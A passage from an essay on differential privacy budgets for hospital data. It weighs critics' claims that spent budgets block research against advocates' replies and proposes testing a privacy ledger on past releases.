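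*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents on US health survey data, where they judge a patient's risk from measurements such as glucose and insulin. Its method divides a total privacy budget among the underlying measurements, but that total is the number of turns multiplied by a fixed ε, so a longer conversation gets a larger budget. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but a hospital would need a total that did not depend on the length of the conversation.

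### When the budget runs out

Critics of fixed budgets object that patients are harmed when the limits prevent research. BIDMC's *Risks of Sharing De-Identified Health Care Data for Research Purposes Are Low* (2022), from the Boston hospital whose records are in MIMIC, quotes a researcher as saying "There is harm when data is not shared". If MIMIC had closed after its first few dozen models, many later findings would have needed another source or would not exist. A spent budget also affects research on rare diseases most, because a hospital that sees a condition twice a year cannot replace a block of patients who have it.

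Releasing many results is difficult even without AI. In NIST's example of 30 related counts, splitting one ε evenly among them puts 30 times as much noise on each, although cleverer methods often add less. *Anonymization*, a 2024 review of the field, finds that differential privacy works well for counts but poorly when an analyst needs very many of them, as in a full cross-tabulation or a time series. There is little evidence on how it performs in ordinary medical studies. *An empirical assessment of differential privacy in real-world observational data*, which used UK Biobank records of asthma patients, screened 1,493 articles and found only six primary studies and one review that met its criteria.

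Advocates have several replies. Dividing records into blocks lets research continue on new patients. One privately trained general model, or one synthetic dataset, can serve many later projects while counting against the budget only once, provided that it is accurate enough. Researchers can keep working with exact data inside a secure environment, and only what leaves it needs to count against the budget. An ethics committee can also revise the ceiling in public, as the Census Bureau did when it raised its total privacy budget.

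The last reply weakens the protection for patients, because if a committee raises the ceiling whenever a good project needs it, the limit is no longer the most that anyone could learn about them. But the critics object to refusing projects, not to keeping a record. Without a ledger, a hospital releases the fortieth model trained on the same patients with no more thought than the first, whereas a committee that keeps one must at least see the total before approving the model.

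### Testing a ledger on past releases

Staff at a secure environment with a few years of exports could find out how much useful research a privacy budget would have prevented. They would charge each past release to the ledger at several plausible values of ε and list the projects that would have exceeded the budget. Reviewers who did not know the result could then rate what those projects had contributed. Staff would also need to retrain some of the remaining models with the required noise, because a project could stay within the budget and still produce a useless model.

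The other half of the test would measure whether privacy losses accumulate in practice as the mathematics allows. Researchers would train 20 ordinary models for different tasks on the same random half of the patients, hold out the rest, and then attack the models one at a time and together. The key result would be how many patients are exposed by the combined attack but not by an attack on any single model.

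If that number is close to zero, testing each model before its release would be enough, and a ledger would mostly add paperwork. If it is large, no check on individual models can protect those patients, and the replay would show whether a ceiling low enough to protect them still allows the research that patients need.
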